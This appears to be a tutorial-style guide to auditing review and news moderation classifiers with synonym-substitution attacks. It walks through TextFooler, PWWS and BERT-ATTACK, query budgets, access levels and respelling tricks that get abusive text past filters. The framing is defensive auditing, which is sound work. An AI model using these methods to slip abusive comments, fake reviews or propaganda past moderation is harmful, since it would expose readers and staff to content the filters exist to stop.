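# Auditing review and news classifiers with synonym-substitution attacks

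## Text classifiers in moderation and the synonym attack

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a reader's comment "acceptable" or "abusive". Websites that publish their users' writing depend on such models because they receive so much of it. Travellers posted 31.1 million reviews on Tripadvisor in 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025).

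A synonym-substitution attack replaces words in a text with others meant to have the same meaning until the classifier changes its decision. Someone can use it to get a forbidden text past a filter. An auditor can use it to find out how much the filter's decisions depend on wording, and whether the site should keep using the filter unchanged.

### Scores, thresholds and decisions

A classifier usually returns a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. The simplest rule is a threshold, which the site's operator picks. The documentation of Moderation API, a commercial moderation service, defines the threshold as the probability at which a text switches from unflagged to flagged. According to an older guide from Coral, whose comment software serves news organisations, publishers could set their own toxicity threshold, with 0.8 as the default.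 Moderation API suggests choosing the threshold more empirically, by comparing the scores of texts that moderators allowed with the scores of texts that they rejected.

A site can apply several thresholds to one score. *Scoring System*, documentation from another vendor, Protecto, gives an example that warns the user when toxicity exceeds 0.6 and blocks the submission when it exceeds 0.85. The example also sends a text to a human reviewer if the insult score exceeds 0.7 or the identity-attack score exceeds 0.5. Under these rules, a rewording that lowers toxicity from 0.90 to 0.80 turns a block into a warning, but a larger drop, from 0.80 to 0.65, crosses no threshold. An auditor therefore needs the site's thresholds as well as its model, because the same drop in score can change the outcome on one site and not on another.

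### Where the classifier sits

In 2024, Tripadvisor's software found that 87.8% of reviews met its standards for posting, rejected 7.3%, and sent 4.9% to moderators. Rewording a review with synonyms could get it posted when the software would otherwise have rejected it or sent it to moderators. The second kind of error is easier to overlook because the software would not have rejected the original review either. Staff may still catch some of these errors, since they moderated 13.5% of all reviews before or after posting, well over the 4.9% that the software flagged.

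Yelp gives its software more authority. Of roughly 22 million reviews that users contributed in 2025, the software recommended about 70% and declined to recommend 17%, staff removed 11%, and the writers themselves took down 2%. The company says that no employee can override the software's decision on an individual review, so nobody corrects a mistaken recommendation by hand, though staff can still remove a review that breaks the rules. But the software uses hundreds of signals about quality, reliability and user activity, and wording is only part of its input. An attack might therefore fool a text classifier inside such a system without changing the system's decision.

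Google's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that in 2025, models and human analysts together blocked or removed over 292 million Google Maps reviews that broke the company's policies. Figures like this count what a platform caught but don't estimate how much got through, which is what an attacker cares about.

News sites tend to keep people closer to the decision. According to The New York Times' *The Comments Section*, a help page for readers, comments appear only after approval, and staff moderate them "with the assistance of technology". *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) describes the process after the newspaper adopted a model trained on its own past moderation decisions. The model estimated the probability that moderators would reject each comment. A histogram showed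 the comments as dots arranged by that probability, and moderators reviewed samples from different parts of it. Because the classifier ranks comments in this process, a reworded comment with a lower score appears among comments that look harmless, and a moderator who samples that part of the histogram may never open it.

Many other outlets publish comments first and have moderators review only those that users flag, which Rajadesingan contrasts with the Times's practice of approving comments before publication. A classifier can also be useful without removing anything. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the widely known comment-scoring service Perspective, says in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* that its scores can be used to help moderators, give commenters feedback and let readers filter comments.

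People already reword their comments by hand to get past moderation filters. Roush (2024), in *How the FT is using AI for its comments section*, quotes a report that the Financial Times's filter catches most sexist and racist comments despite the "sophisticated language" readers use to get around it. This is one newsroom's impression, not a count, but it is evidence that such attackers exist outside the laboratory.

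### What "review" and "news" can mean

Classifiers that take the same kind of text as input can have very different tasks. For restaurant reviews, the task may be to separate praise from complaint or to detect reviews that no genuine customer wrote. For news, it may be to sort articles by subject or to detect manipulative writing.

| Task | Question | What settles the correct label |
|---|---|---|
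| Review sentiment | Is the writer pleased or displeased? | The opinion in the text, often read off the star rating |
| Fake-review detection | Did a genuine customer write this from experience? | Who wrote it and why |
| News topic | Which subject does the item belong to? | The subject matter |
| Hyperpartisan news | Does the article read like one from a strongly partisan outlet? | In the usual dataset, the bias of the outlet |
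| Propaganda | Does the passage persuade by emotional appeal, fallacy or a similar technique? | Expert annotation of the passage |

A guest may post a furious review of a hotel, but the hotel's owner may not post a glowing one, even in words that would be acceptable from a real guest. Tripadvisor attributes 54% of the review fraud it found in 2024 to "review boosting", in which owners, employees or other affiliates post praise of their own business. The text alone cannot fully settle such cases, which helps to explain why Yelp's software also uses data on user activity.

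News labels also need careful interpretation. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) uses a hyperpartisan-news dataset in which every article inherits its label from its source, whose bias journalists had assessed. A neutral weather report from a hyperpartisan outlet would therefore be labelled hyperpartisan. The paper's propaganda dataset has more detailed labels. Professional annotators marked uses of 14 propaganda techniques in 371 newspaper articles, and a sentence counts as propaganda if it overlaps with any marked passage, even if what it says is true.

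Most research on synonym attacks uses sentiment and topic data rather than moderation decisions. Four datasets are common. MR contains single sentences from film reviews and IMDB contains whole film reviews, both labelled positive or negative. The Yelp dataset labels reviews with one or two stars negative and those with four or five positive. AG News has four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), an influential early study of the attack, uses all four and a single fake-news dataset. Przybyła and colleagues found that work on misinformation tasks was relatively rare, and the one earlier reusable benchmark they knew of also used topic and sentiment data.

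A high attack success rate on the Yelp dataset shows that rewording can make a sentiment model label a complaint as praise, but it does not measure how easily a fake review passes Yelp's own filter. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) similarly distinguishes sorting news or reviews, where an error may matter little, from blocking hate speech or known misinformation.

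### An adversarial example

An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it even though the correct label has not changed. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates such a change with an enthusiastic film review in which "movie" is replaced with "film". The review is still positive, so if a classifier labelled the original positive and the altered version negative, the altered version would be an adversarial example.

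Przybyła and colleagues report a case from a test on propaganda detection. The original sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and insists that the Trump administration has been firm with Russia. Annotators had labelled it propaganda, and the classifier, a BiLSTM neural network, gave it the same label with 94.76% confidence. The attack program BERT-ATTACK then tried 26 reformulations and produced a version that replaced one word, "Despite", with "Given". The classifier labelled this version "no propaganda" with 54.65% confidence.

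The attack lowered the propaganda score from 94.76% to 45.35%, just under the 50% needed for that label when there are only two classes. A site that flagged everything above 40% would still have caught the altered sentence, and the attack would have had to keep searching.

The example also has a weakness, because "despite" and "given" are not synonyms. "Despite" sets the hysteria aside, while "given" takes it as a premise. Przybyła and colleagues count the result as a good adversarial example because the change in meaning is small. The loaded phrase about hysteria, which is presumably what makes the sentence propaganda, is still there, so the label probably still applies. It is less clear that the meaning is unchanged, and an auditor with a strict standard might reject the example. For an audit, an example is valid if human judges agree that both the label and the meaning are unchanged.

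*S-GBT* (2026), a paper on guaranteed resistance to word substitution, states formally what a classifier would have to do to withstand every such change. Take a text $x$ of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ with correct label $y$, and give each word $w_i$ a set $S(w_i)$ of permitted synonyms. The possible rewordings make up a set $R(x)$, and each of them takes one word from every bracket, in order:

$$R(x) = (\{w_1\} \cup S(w_1)) \times (\{w_2\} \cup S(w_2)) \times \dots \times (\{w_N\} \cup S(w_N)).$$

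The classifier $f$ is robust on $x$ if $f(x') = f(x) = y$ for every $x'$ in that set. That is, $f$ classifies $x$ correctly, and replacing any combination of words with any of their synonyms does not change its decision.

The number of possible versions of a sentence grows quickly with the number of replaceable words. If ten words have four synonyms each, each position has five choices, counting the original word, which makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, versions. A classifier is robust only if it labels all of them correctly, so an attacker needs to find just one error. Attack programs find one without trying every version, typically by first replacing the words that most influence the classifier's score.

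The definition also depends on the synonym sets. *S-GBT* builds them from words that lie close together in an embedding space, which represents words as points and tends to place those with similar uses near each other. These sets can include words that no reader would accept as synonyms, so a classifier can fail the formal test on a rewording that a human judge would reject.

Large language models share this weakness with older, smaller models. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which a minimal synonym substitution flips a large language model's sentiment prediction. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that size alone doesn't make a model safe.

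### Why high clean accuracy does not reveal the weakness

Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered test texts, which the developer sets aside before training. The test includes only the author's wording of each text, so a classifier can score very well while failing on many of the millions of other possible wordings.

Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered text and under attack for BERT, a language model they had trained on each task. On the Yelp reviews, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6% under attack, and on AG News it fell from 94.2% to 12.5%. On the fake-news data it fell from 97.8% to 19.3%, so its accuracy under attack was about three times as high as on Yelp, even though its accuracy on unaltered text was nearly the same.

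These results are historical and need some discounting. The attack changed an average of 13.9% of the words in the Yelp reviews, or about 21 words in a review of average length, which is a much heavier edit than changing "Despite" to "Given". An automatic similarity check screened the altered texts, but no person confirmed that the Yelp and AG News texts had kept their meaning, because the study's human judges rated only film-review sentences and a separate set of sentence pairs. The share of valid examples may be much lower than the collapse in accuracy suggests.

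Even without an attacker, clean accuracy tends to overstate how well a model works. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out test data often contain the same biases as the training data, so a model can score well by relying on words that only happen to correlate with the label. Their alternative includes the invariance test, which makes a change that should not affect the label and checks whether the prediction stays the same. When they replaced neutral words with other neutral words in tweets about airlines, commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 9.4% and 16.2% of the tests. They used the same tests for every model, whereas an attacker would search for the wording that most hurts a particular one. An average over ordinary texts is therefore the wrong statistic for a filter that people have a motive to evade.

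### How an audit differs from a benchmark

A benchmark fixes the tasks, data and scoring so that researchers can compare many classifiers or attacks. BODEGA, a benchmark built by Przybyła and colleagues, gives attack programs about 400 texts for each of four misinformation tasks. An audit, by contrast, examines one system in one use and has to inform one decision about it. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes an AI audit as a formalised evaluation that an organisation carries out systematically, and lists benchmarks as only one form this evaluation may take.

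*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that some authors extend "audit" to cover the whole process of designing and deploying a system, but it reserves the word for examinations of the technology. A synonym-attack audit fits this narrower sense, though it has to examine the threshold and the human reviewers as well as the model.

Singhal and Pacheco (2025) audited Yelp in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* and found that its software disproportionately placed reviews by less-established users in the "not recommended" category. The audit concerned fairness and involved no synonym attack, but it shows the benefit of focusing on one platform. No benchmark could have produced this finding, because it concerns Yelp's software and the people who write on Yelp.

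A site with a pipeline like Tripadvisor's could run a synonym-attack audit by rewording reviews that its filter currently rejects and counting how many valid examples the filter then posts at the site's actual thresholds. The site might use that count to decide whether to keep posting high-scoring reviews automatically or send more of them to staff. A published result for BERT on AG News would give the site a reason to run the audit but would help very little with that decision.

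An audit's result also applies only to the system tested. Perspective will stop operating after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A publisher that replaces it with another classifier cannot assume that the old audit's findings apply to the new system.

Tailoring the test to the system has a drawback. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that platforms change so fast that auditing them may call for new methods instead of an accepted benchmark, but that the choice of method then becomes a commercial decision with unclear effects on the result. An auditor who can choose the texts, the permitted synonyms and the number of attempts can make almost any classifier look strong or weak, unless those choices are written down before testing begins.

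## Setting the scope of the audit

The choices an auditor makes before testing are like the rules of a game between an attacker and a defender. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) analyse adversarial examples as such a game, and complain that most researchers who proposed defences had studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. An auditor can make the same mistake, so the safest course is to start from the decision the site has to make and derive the other choices from it.

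### The decision the audit serves

Before a first release, the classifier has made no live decisions, so the auditor has to find texts elsewhere, usually in the site's archive of reviews that staff approved or removed. The auditor should exclude reviews the developers trained it on, because the classifier may do unusually well on those.

If the site is choosing between two models, the auditor should test both on the same original texts but run the attack separately on each. Altered texts made to fool model A may not fool model B, and reusing them would make B look stronger than it is. The attack success rate can also mislead, because it counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose A gets 90 of 100 texts right and the attack flips 45 of them, while B gets 70 right and the attack flips 28. B has the lower attack success rate (40% against 50%), but A classifies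 more texts correctly after the attack (45 against 42). The auditor should therefore compare the models' success rates on texts that both got right, and also report accuracy under attack for the whole sample.

A periodic check needs to reuse some of the texts and all of the settings from the previous audit. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from a change in the classifier or in the test. The check also needs recent texts, since the subjects and vocabulary of reviews change. Rerunning the altered texts from the previous audit is easy but proves little. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, because the defender can train on samples of the attack. A periodic check should therefore include a new search for substitutions that fool the current version.

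### Which error matters

A filter can let a forbidden text through or remove a legitimate one. To test for the first error, the auditor starts with forbidden texts that the filter currently stops. At a site like Tripadvisor, a random sample would contain few of these, so it is better to sample from the rejected reviews and have staff confirm that each one breaks a rule. Forbidden texts that the filter already misses need no attack, though the auditor should still count them.

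To test for the second error, the auditor starts with acceptable reviews that the filter posts and looks for rewordings that it would remove. Harsh but fair complaints are good candidates because they probably score closer to the threshold than praise does. How much effort each error deserves depends on how much it harms the site.

A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one particular error, such as an abusive review being posted, whereas any error will do for an untargeted attack. In a news classifier with four topics, for example, an untargeted attack on a sports story succeeds if the classifier assigns any other topic, and a targeted one might succeed only if the classifier chooses "business". With two classes, the results of an untargeted attack combine errors in both directions.

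Przybyła and colleagues run both targeted and untargeted attacks in their BODEGA benchmark. The targeted attack uses only non-credible texts that the classifier correctly identified. The untargeted attack uses every text and counts any change of decision as a success, even one that corrects a mistake. An audit should leave out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

Targeted attacks can score higher or lower than untargeted ones, depending on the task. BODEGA's main score, from 0 to 1, is higher for attacks that change the decision while keeping the text similar. Against BERT, the best score on rumour detection was 0.20 untargeted and 0.39 targeted, but on fact checking it was 0.53 untargeted and 0.41 targeted. A site worried about one kind of error therefore can't rely on a pooled figure. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked toxicity and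 hate-speech classifiers only in the direction that hides abuse, which they considered more practical.

### What the tester can see

| Access | What the tester sees | When it suits an audit |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals, including its weights | The site owns the model and wants a demanding test |
| Grey-box | Scores and the general design | The site can supply scores, and attackers may know or guess the type of model |
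| Black-box | Outputs only, sometimes including a score | An outsider tests a commercial service |
| Label-only | The decision, with no score | The audit imitates an ordinary user |

White-box access lets the tester compute how strongly each part of the input influences the decision and change the most influential parts. It is reassuring if a classifier withstands a good white-box attack, because most real attackers know less about the classifier. White-box access helps less with text than with images, however, because the calculated change may not correspond to an actual word.

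Przybyła and colleagues argue that grey-box access fits a deployed filter best. Platforms rarely publish their models and probably update them often, so white-box access gives the attacker too much information. Black-box access, as they define it, gives too little, because some information about a model may get out and developers tend to reuse the same few designs. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, likewise states that the wide use of standard architectures and shared pretrained models has made classifiers less diverse, which increases the risk of attack. BODEGA accordingly uses grey-box access, giving the attacker a numerical score for any text, a general description of the model, and its training data.

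The weak point in this argument is the assumption that attackers can see the classifier's score. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object that someone trying to post an offensive message learns only whether the system passed or rejected it. The usual attacks need more information than that. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes an attacker who picks changes that each lower the probability of the correct label until the prediction flips. If a site with a threshold of 0.80 shows only decisions, an attacker whose rewording lowers an abuse score from 0.94 to 0.82 sees a rejection and can't tell that the change helped. Przybyła and colleagues concede that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, though they think regulation may change that.

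An attacker can infer from shared designs what kind of model a site probably uses, but not what score it gives a particular comment. The attacker can partly get around this by training a substitute classifier and reading its scores. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting texts also fool the real filter. Le and colleagues report that Google's Perspective service was vulnerable to texts prepared against a separate BERT classifier. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) therefore go too far in *Know Thine Enemy* when they say that adversarial examples work only against the model for which the attacker found them.

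A site auditing its own filter can sensibly default to grey-box access, because this tests the filter against a capable attacker and the site already has the scores. The auditor can then repeat the attack on some of the texts with label-only access. The difference between the two results roughly shows how much hiding the scores protects the site.

### The query budget

A query budget caps how many texts the attack program may submit for each original it tries to alter. Raising the cap can only help a given attack, so a success rate means little unless the auditor states the budget.

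BODEGA records the number of queries but does not cap it. Przybyła and colleagues reason that services differ widely in how many submissions they allow, and that an attacker who has the training data can query a substitute model as often as they like. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, think attacks that need hundreds of queries per text are unlikely in practice.

Attack programs can need fewer queries per text if they learn from earlier attempts. XARELLO, the attack program in *Know Thine Enemy*, practises on a classifier before attacking it. In the most favourable test, it needed about 5 queries per text where an established attack needed 133. Przybyła and colleagues note that a platform is more likely to tolerate 5 similar messages in a row. But the practice took between 320,000 and 1.6 million attempts, because it covered 3,200 texts in each of 20 rounds, with 5 to 25 attempts per text.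 Auditors who cap queries should state whether practice attempts count towards the cap.

The budget also depends on access. In tests on sentence-pair data, *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports an average of 13 to 16 queries per successful attack for its trained attacker, versus 1,000 for the label-only methods in the comparison. A strict limit on submissions doesn't rule out every attack. *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents an attack that sends no queries to the target, and tests it on models that detect disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information.

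If the filter is already live, the auditor can base the query budget on the site's resubmission limits. Otherwise, the auditor can run the attack once with a high query cap and report how many texts it had flipped after, say, 5, 50 and 500 queries. Readers can then use the figure that fits the attacker they have in mind.

### Whether real abusers use synonyms

Most of the direct evidence concerns respelling. Le and colleagues collected over 600,000 altered spellings that people had written, such as "republikan" and "dirrrty", from about 18 million sentences. They also checked how many respellings of offensive words occur in real comments. Of the respellings produced by TextBugger, an attack program designed to imitate human typing errors, 52% appeared on Reddit but only 7% appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. For the respellings in their own collection, the figures were 82%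 and 56%. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, likewise argue that attacks on individual characters are more realistic on social media than paraphrases.

None of this shows that abusers avoid synonyms. Le and colleagues searched for words that sound alike and differ by a few letters, so their method could not have found synonyms. Synonyms are also much harder to count, because nothing in a comment shows that its writer chose "dim" to avoid a filter that catches "stupid". The Financial Times's experience with its comment filter is a hint that some people reword.

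Chen and colleagues criticize much of the research that claims to expose security problems for using tasks such as sentiment analysis, where nobody is trying to get past a filter, and for requiring that changes be hard to notice. They argue that real abusers mainly want to pass the filter and keep the offensive meaning, with as little effort as possible. In their example, PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary database, changed "toaster" to "wassailer" in a crude sentence and made the sentence meaningless. Their realistic alternative put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end.

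ROCKET is a program built from simple tricks of this kind, and it uses only the classifier's decisions. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, it succeeded on 72.4% of texts with about 19 queries each. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with suggestions from a language model, succeeded on 56.8% with 139 queries, and PWWS on only 9.9%. On Amazon reviews of beauty products, BERT-ATTACK did slightly better than ROCKET (43.0% against 38.7%) but needed over seven times as many queries. We can learn little about fake reviews from the Amazon result, because the label records only whether a review was marked as verified, and a review without that mark may still be genuine.

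For abusive comments, this is a strong argument against testing only synonyms. A site that mainly fears abuse should add a respelling attack, or it may spend its effort on the less likely threat. The argument is weaker for fake reviews and manipulative news, which have to persuade readers. If a hotel owner writes a fake review praising the "w0nderful br eakfast", readers will suspect it, but they won't notice "delightful" in place of "wonderful". Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

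A synonym attack starts with a fixed text and has to preserve its content, but someone writing a fake review can start with any text. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attacks that must preserve a given text's content from those where the attacker can submit anything that looks genuine. They cite earlier work on spam that separates getting one particular message through a filter from getting any message through. A hotel owner who wants fake praise can use any convincing review, so even if every synonym attack on a fake-review detector failed, the owner could still try a different review.

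### Testing ordinary rewording

An audit can be useful even if nobody is attacking the classifier. Two diners may describe the same cold soup and rude waiter in different words, and a reliable filter should treat their reviews alike. Chen and colleagues list evaluation, which tests how a model handles varied input from users, as a separate role for adversarial examples, and they criticize only work that claims to be about security.

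In an audit of ordinary rewording, access and query budgets matter much less because nobody is searching for a weakness, but the substitutions must be ones that people would naturally write. The auditor should also draw rewordings at random, because finding a wording that would get a fair complaint removed doesn't show how often customers would happen to use it.

The two methods can produce very different results. When Le and colleagues randomly respelled between a quarter and half of the words in toxic comments, Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to between 0.90 and 0.82. When they searched for the most damaging respellings, it fell to 0.12. The search also drew on machine-made respellings, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is too large to ignore. An auditor would be badly wrong to quote 0.12 as a measure of the filter's everyday performance, or 0.82 to 0.90 as a measure of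 its resistance to attack.

### A scope statement

Larkspoon, an invented restaurant-review site, plans to introduce a filter for reviews that abuse restaurant staff. Before testing begins, the site and its auditor might agree on the following page.

| Item | Agreed scope |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the filter may post and reject reviews at first release without a member of staff reading them. |
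| System | Version 1.0 of the classifier. It rejects reviews with an abuse score of 0.80 or more and posts the rest. |
| Main error | The filter posts an abusive review after someone rewords it. |
| Texts for the main error | 300 reviews from the past six months that staff removed for abuse and the filter rejects. None comes from the training data. |
| Attack | Targeted. It succeeds if the score falls below 0.80 and human judges accept the altered review as a valid example. |
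| Permitted changes | Synonyms only. The program may not change names, numbers or negations. |
| Access | Grey-box for all 300 reviews. The auditor repeats the attack with label-only access on 100 of them. |
| Query budget | 500 per review with grey-box access, with results also given at 5 and 50. The label-only attack stops at 5, because Larkspoon will suspend an account after five rejected submissions in a day. Practice on the filter before the test is not allowed. |
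| Second error | The filter removes an acceptable review because of its wording. |
| Texts for the second error | 300 reviews that staff approved and the filter posts, half of them harsh complaints. The auditor makes ten random rewordings of each, without searching for failures, and human judges check a sample. |
| Assumed attacker | An angry customer with time to spare, who may know what type of model Larkspoon uses but cannot see its scores. The grey-box test is deliberately harder than this. |
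| Comparison | A respelling attack on 100 of the abusive reviews, because abusers are known to respell words. |
| Outside the scope | Fake reviews, photographs, reviews in languages other than English, and signals from user accounts. |
| Changes | The auditor records any departure from this page, with the date and the reason, and reports results for the original plan as well. |

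## Generating the altered texts

The auditor needs a program that rewords each text and submits the results to the classifier. Researchers have published many such programs, and on the same classifier one may succeed on 85% of texts and another on 14%. Readers therefore need to know how an attack works to interpret its success rate.

### The four parts of an attack

A synonym-substitution attack combines a goal that defines success, a source that proposes replacements for each word, constraints that exclude some of those replacements, and a search method that decides which changes to try and in what order. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) focus on the sources and constraints because, they note, most attacks choose the words to change in similar ways.

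TextAttack, an open-source toolkit, lets the auditor set each part of an attack separately. One example in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* attacks film reviews using beam search, takes replacement words from an embedding space, and changes at most two words per review. OpenAttack, also open-source, includes ready-made versions of several published attacks. With either toolkit, the auditor writes a short wrapper that passes texts to the site's classifier and returns its scores.

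TextAttack's default untargeted goal treats the class with the highest score as the decision, so with two classes an attack succeeds only when the correct class falls below 0.50. But Larkspoon's threshold is 0.80. If a rewording lowers an abuse score from 0.94 to 0.78, the site would post the review, while TextAttack would keep searching and might eventually record a failure. The auditor should replace the default goal with the site's own rule.

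### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is the program that Jin and colleagues used in their tests of BERT. It needs the classifier's scores but not its internals.

TextFooler begins by measuring how much each word matters. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text, and records how far the correct label's score falls. For a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, the importance of word $w_i$ is

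$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}),$$

where $F_Y$ is the score for $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion alone changes the decision, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word further up the ranking. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, it collects the 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space. An ordinary embedding would be a poor source, because opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" occur in similar sentences and can end up close together. TextFooler uses a "counter-fitted" embedding, whose makers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. A neighbour stays on the list if its cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.7, where 1 means that the two word vectors point in the same direction.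 (The released code uses 0.5.)

TextFooler then applies two filters. It discards words with a different part of speech from the original, then puts each remaining word into the text and compares the result with the original text using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector. According to Chiang and Lee, this comparison covers only the changed word and seven words on either side, so it doesn't measure how much a long review has changed overall.

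TextFooler submits only the candidates that pass. If any of them change the decision, it picks the one among those with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and moves to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

A sentiment classifier gives the invented review "The plot is thin but the cast is delightful and funny" a score of 0.91 and labels it positive. The label changes if the score falls below 0.50.

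| Step | Positive score for each text submitted | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the original | 0.91 | 1 |
| Delete each of the 11 words in turn | Without "delightful" 0.62, "funny" 0.74, "cast" 0.88, "plot" 0.90, "thin" 0.95; the other six are stop words | 12 |
| Replace "delightful" | "lovely" 0.87, "charming" 0.85, "enjoyable" 0.78, "nice" 0.70, "pleasant" 0.63 | 17 |
| Keep "pleasant" and replace "funny" | "humorous" 0.53, "amusing" 0.46, "comical" 0.41, "laughable" 0.18 | 21 |

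Deleting "delightful" lowers the score by 0.29, more than any other deletion, so TextFooler starts with that word. Deleting "thin" raises the score because it removes the only complaint. Five neighbours of "delightful" pass the filters, which run on the auditor's own computer and so use no queries. None of the five changes the decision, so TextFooler substitutes "pleasant" and moves on to "funny". Three replacements for "funny" then change the decision. "Laughable" gives by far the lowest score, but TextFooler chooses "amusing" because it keeps the sentence closest to the original. After 21 queries, the result is "The plot is thin but the cast is pleasant and amusing". "Pleasant" is weaker praise than "delightful", and human judges would have to decide whether the example is valid.

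This kind of search is greedy because it makes the best choice at each step and never revisits earlier choices. TextFooler, for example, does not check whether it could now restore "delightful" and still fool the classifier.

### Other sources of replacement words

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words by sense. PWWS accepts synonyms of any sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence, and has no similarity threshold. It also replaces names, for instance swapping a place name for the most frequent place name that never occurs in texts of the correct class. This can easily change a fact, and Larkspoon's scope statement forbids it. TextAttack's version uses only the WordNet synonyms.

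BERT-ATTACK and BAE get their candidates from a masked language model, which is trained to predict missing words from their context. An attack can hide a word and use the model's top predictions for the gap, or leave the word visible and use the model's alternatives for that position. These candidates usually read smoothly, but they can change the sentence's meaning, for example by replacing "excellent" with "terrible" in "The service was excellent."

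A large language model can also supply the candidates. The auditor can mark one word and ask for replacements, which then go through the usual search, or ask for complete rewordings and submit each one to the classifier. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) suggest the word-by-word approach because masked models can propose antonyms of the original word, but they leave it to future work. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) also leave it to future work in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, and expect it to need more computing power.

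A language model asked to substitute only synonyms may also reorder the sentence or drop a detail. The auditor should run the same checks on its output as on any other candidate, and report complete rewordings separately, because they test more than synonym substitution. The auditor should also save every rewording, since a hosted model may produce different ones later.

### How much the constraints explain

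In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on the same BERT models, using 1,000 AG News texts and 1,000 Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. They then required every replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the counter-fitted embedding, a rule TextFooler already had.

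| Attack | Candidates per word | Main constraints | Success on AG News / Yelp | Success with the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 embedding neighbours | Word similarity 0.5, sentence similarity 0.878 | 85.0% / 90.5% | Unchanged |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | No similarity limit | 65.0% / 92.2% | 16.4% / 33.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 48 from a masked model | Sentence similarity 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% / 93.5% | 20.7% / 49.5% |
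| BAE | 50 from a masked model | Sentence similarity 0.936 | 14.3% / 31.5% | 0.3% / 0.4% |

BERT-ATTACK and BAE draw replacement words from nearly the same source, but BAE requires much higher sentence similarity, which probably explains most of the gap between them. The added rule cuts the AG News success rates of PWWS and BERT-ATTACK by about three quarters. Most of their successes there depended on at least one replacement that is not near the original word in the embedding.

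The rule removes none of TextFooler's candidates, because they all come from the embedding that the rule uses, while few of a masked model's suggestions are likely to pass. TextFooler's result in the last column therefore doesn't show that it has the best search. A high success rate under these constraints also doesn't guarantee good examples, since human judges rejected most of the substitutions from all four attacks.

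The effect of a constraint also depends on which other constraints are in place. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence check, BERT's accuracy under attack on film-review sentences fell only from 11.5% to 6.2%, presumably because the other filters had already excluded many of the worst candidates.

For an audit, the best approach is to derive one set of constraints from the scope statement and apply it to every attack. Otherwise the attack with the loosest constraints will usually look strongest. The scope statement should also set the similarity thresholds.

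### Other ways to search

PWWS tries every synonym of every word separately on the original text and remembers the best one for each word. It also measures each word's saliency, the fall in the correct label's score when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. If $\Delta P_i^*$ is the fall that the best synonym for word $i$ causes and $S$ is the list of saliencies, PWWS makes its replacements in descending order of

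$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i^*.$$

The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. A word comes early in the replacement order if it matters to the classifier and has an effective synonym.

Ren and colleagues compared this order with simpler ones, using WordNet synonyms throughout. On IMDB film reviews, random substitution reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 45.4% and changed 22.0% of the words. Replacing words in reading order with the best synonym for each reduced accuracy to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.5% and changed only 3.8%. Choosing good synonyms accounted for most of the further drop in accuracy beyond random substitution, and the better order mainly reduced the number of words changed. PWWS can miss synonyms that work only in combination, because it scores each one alone.

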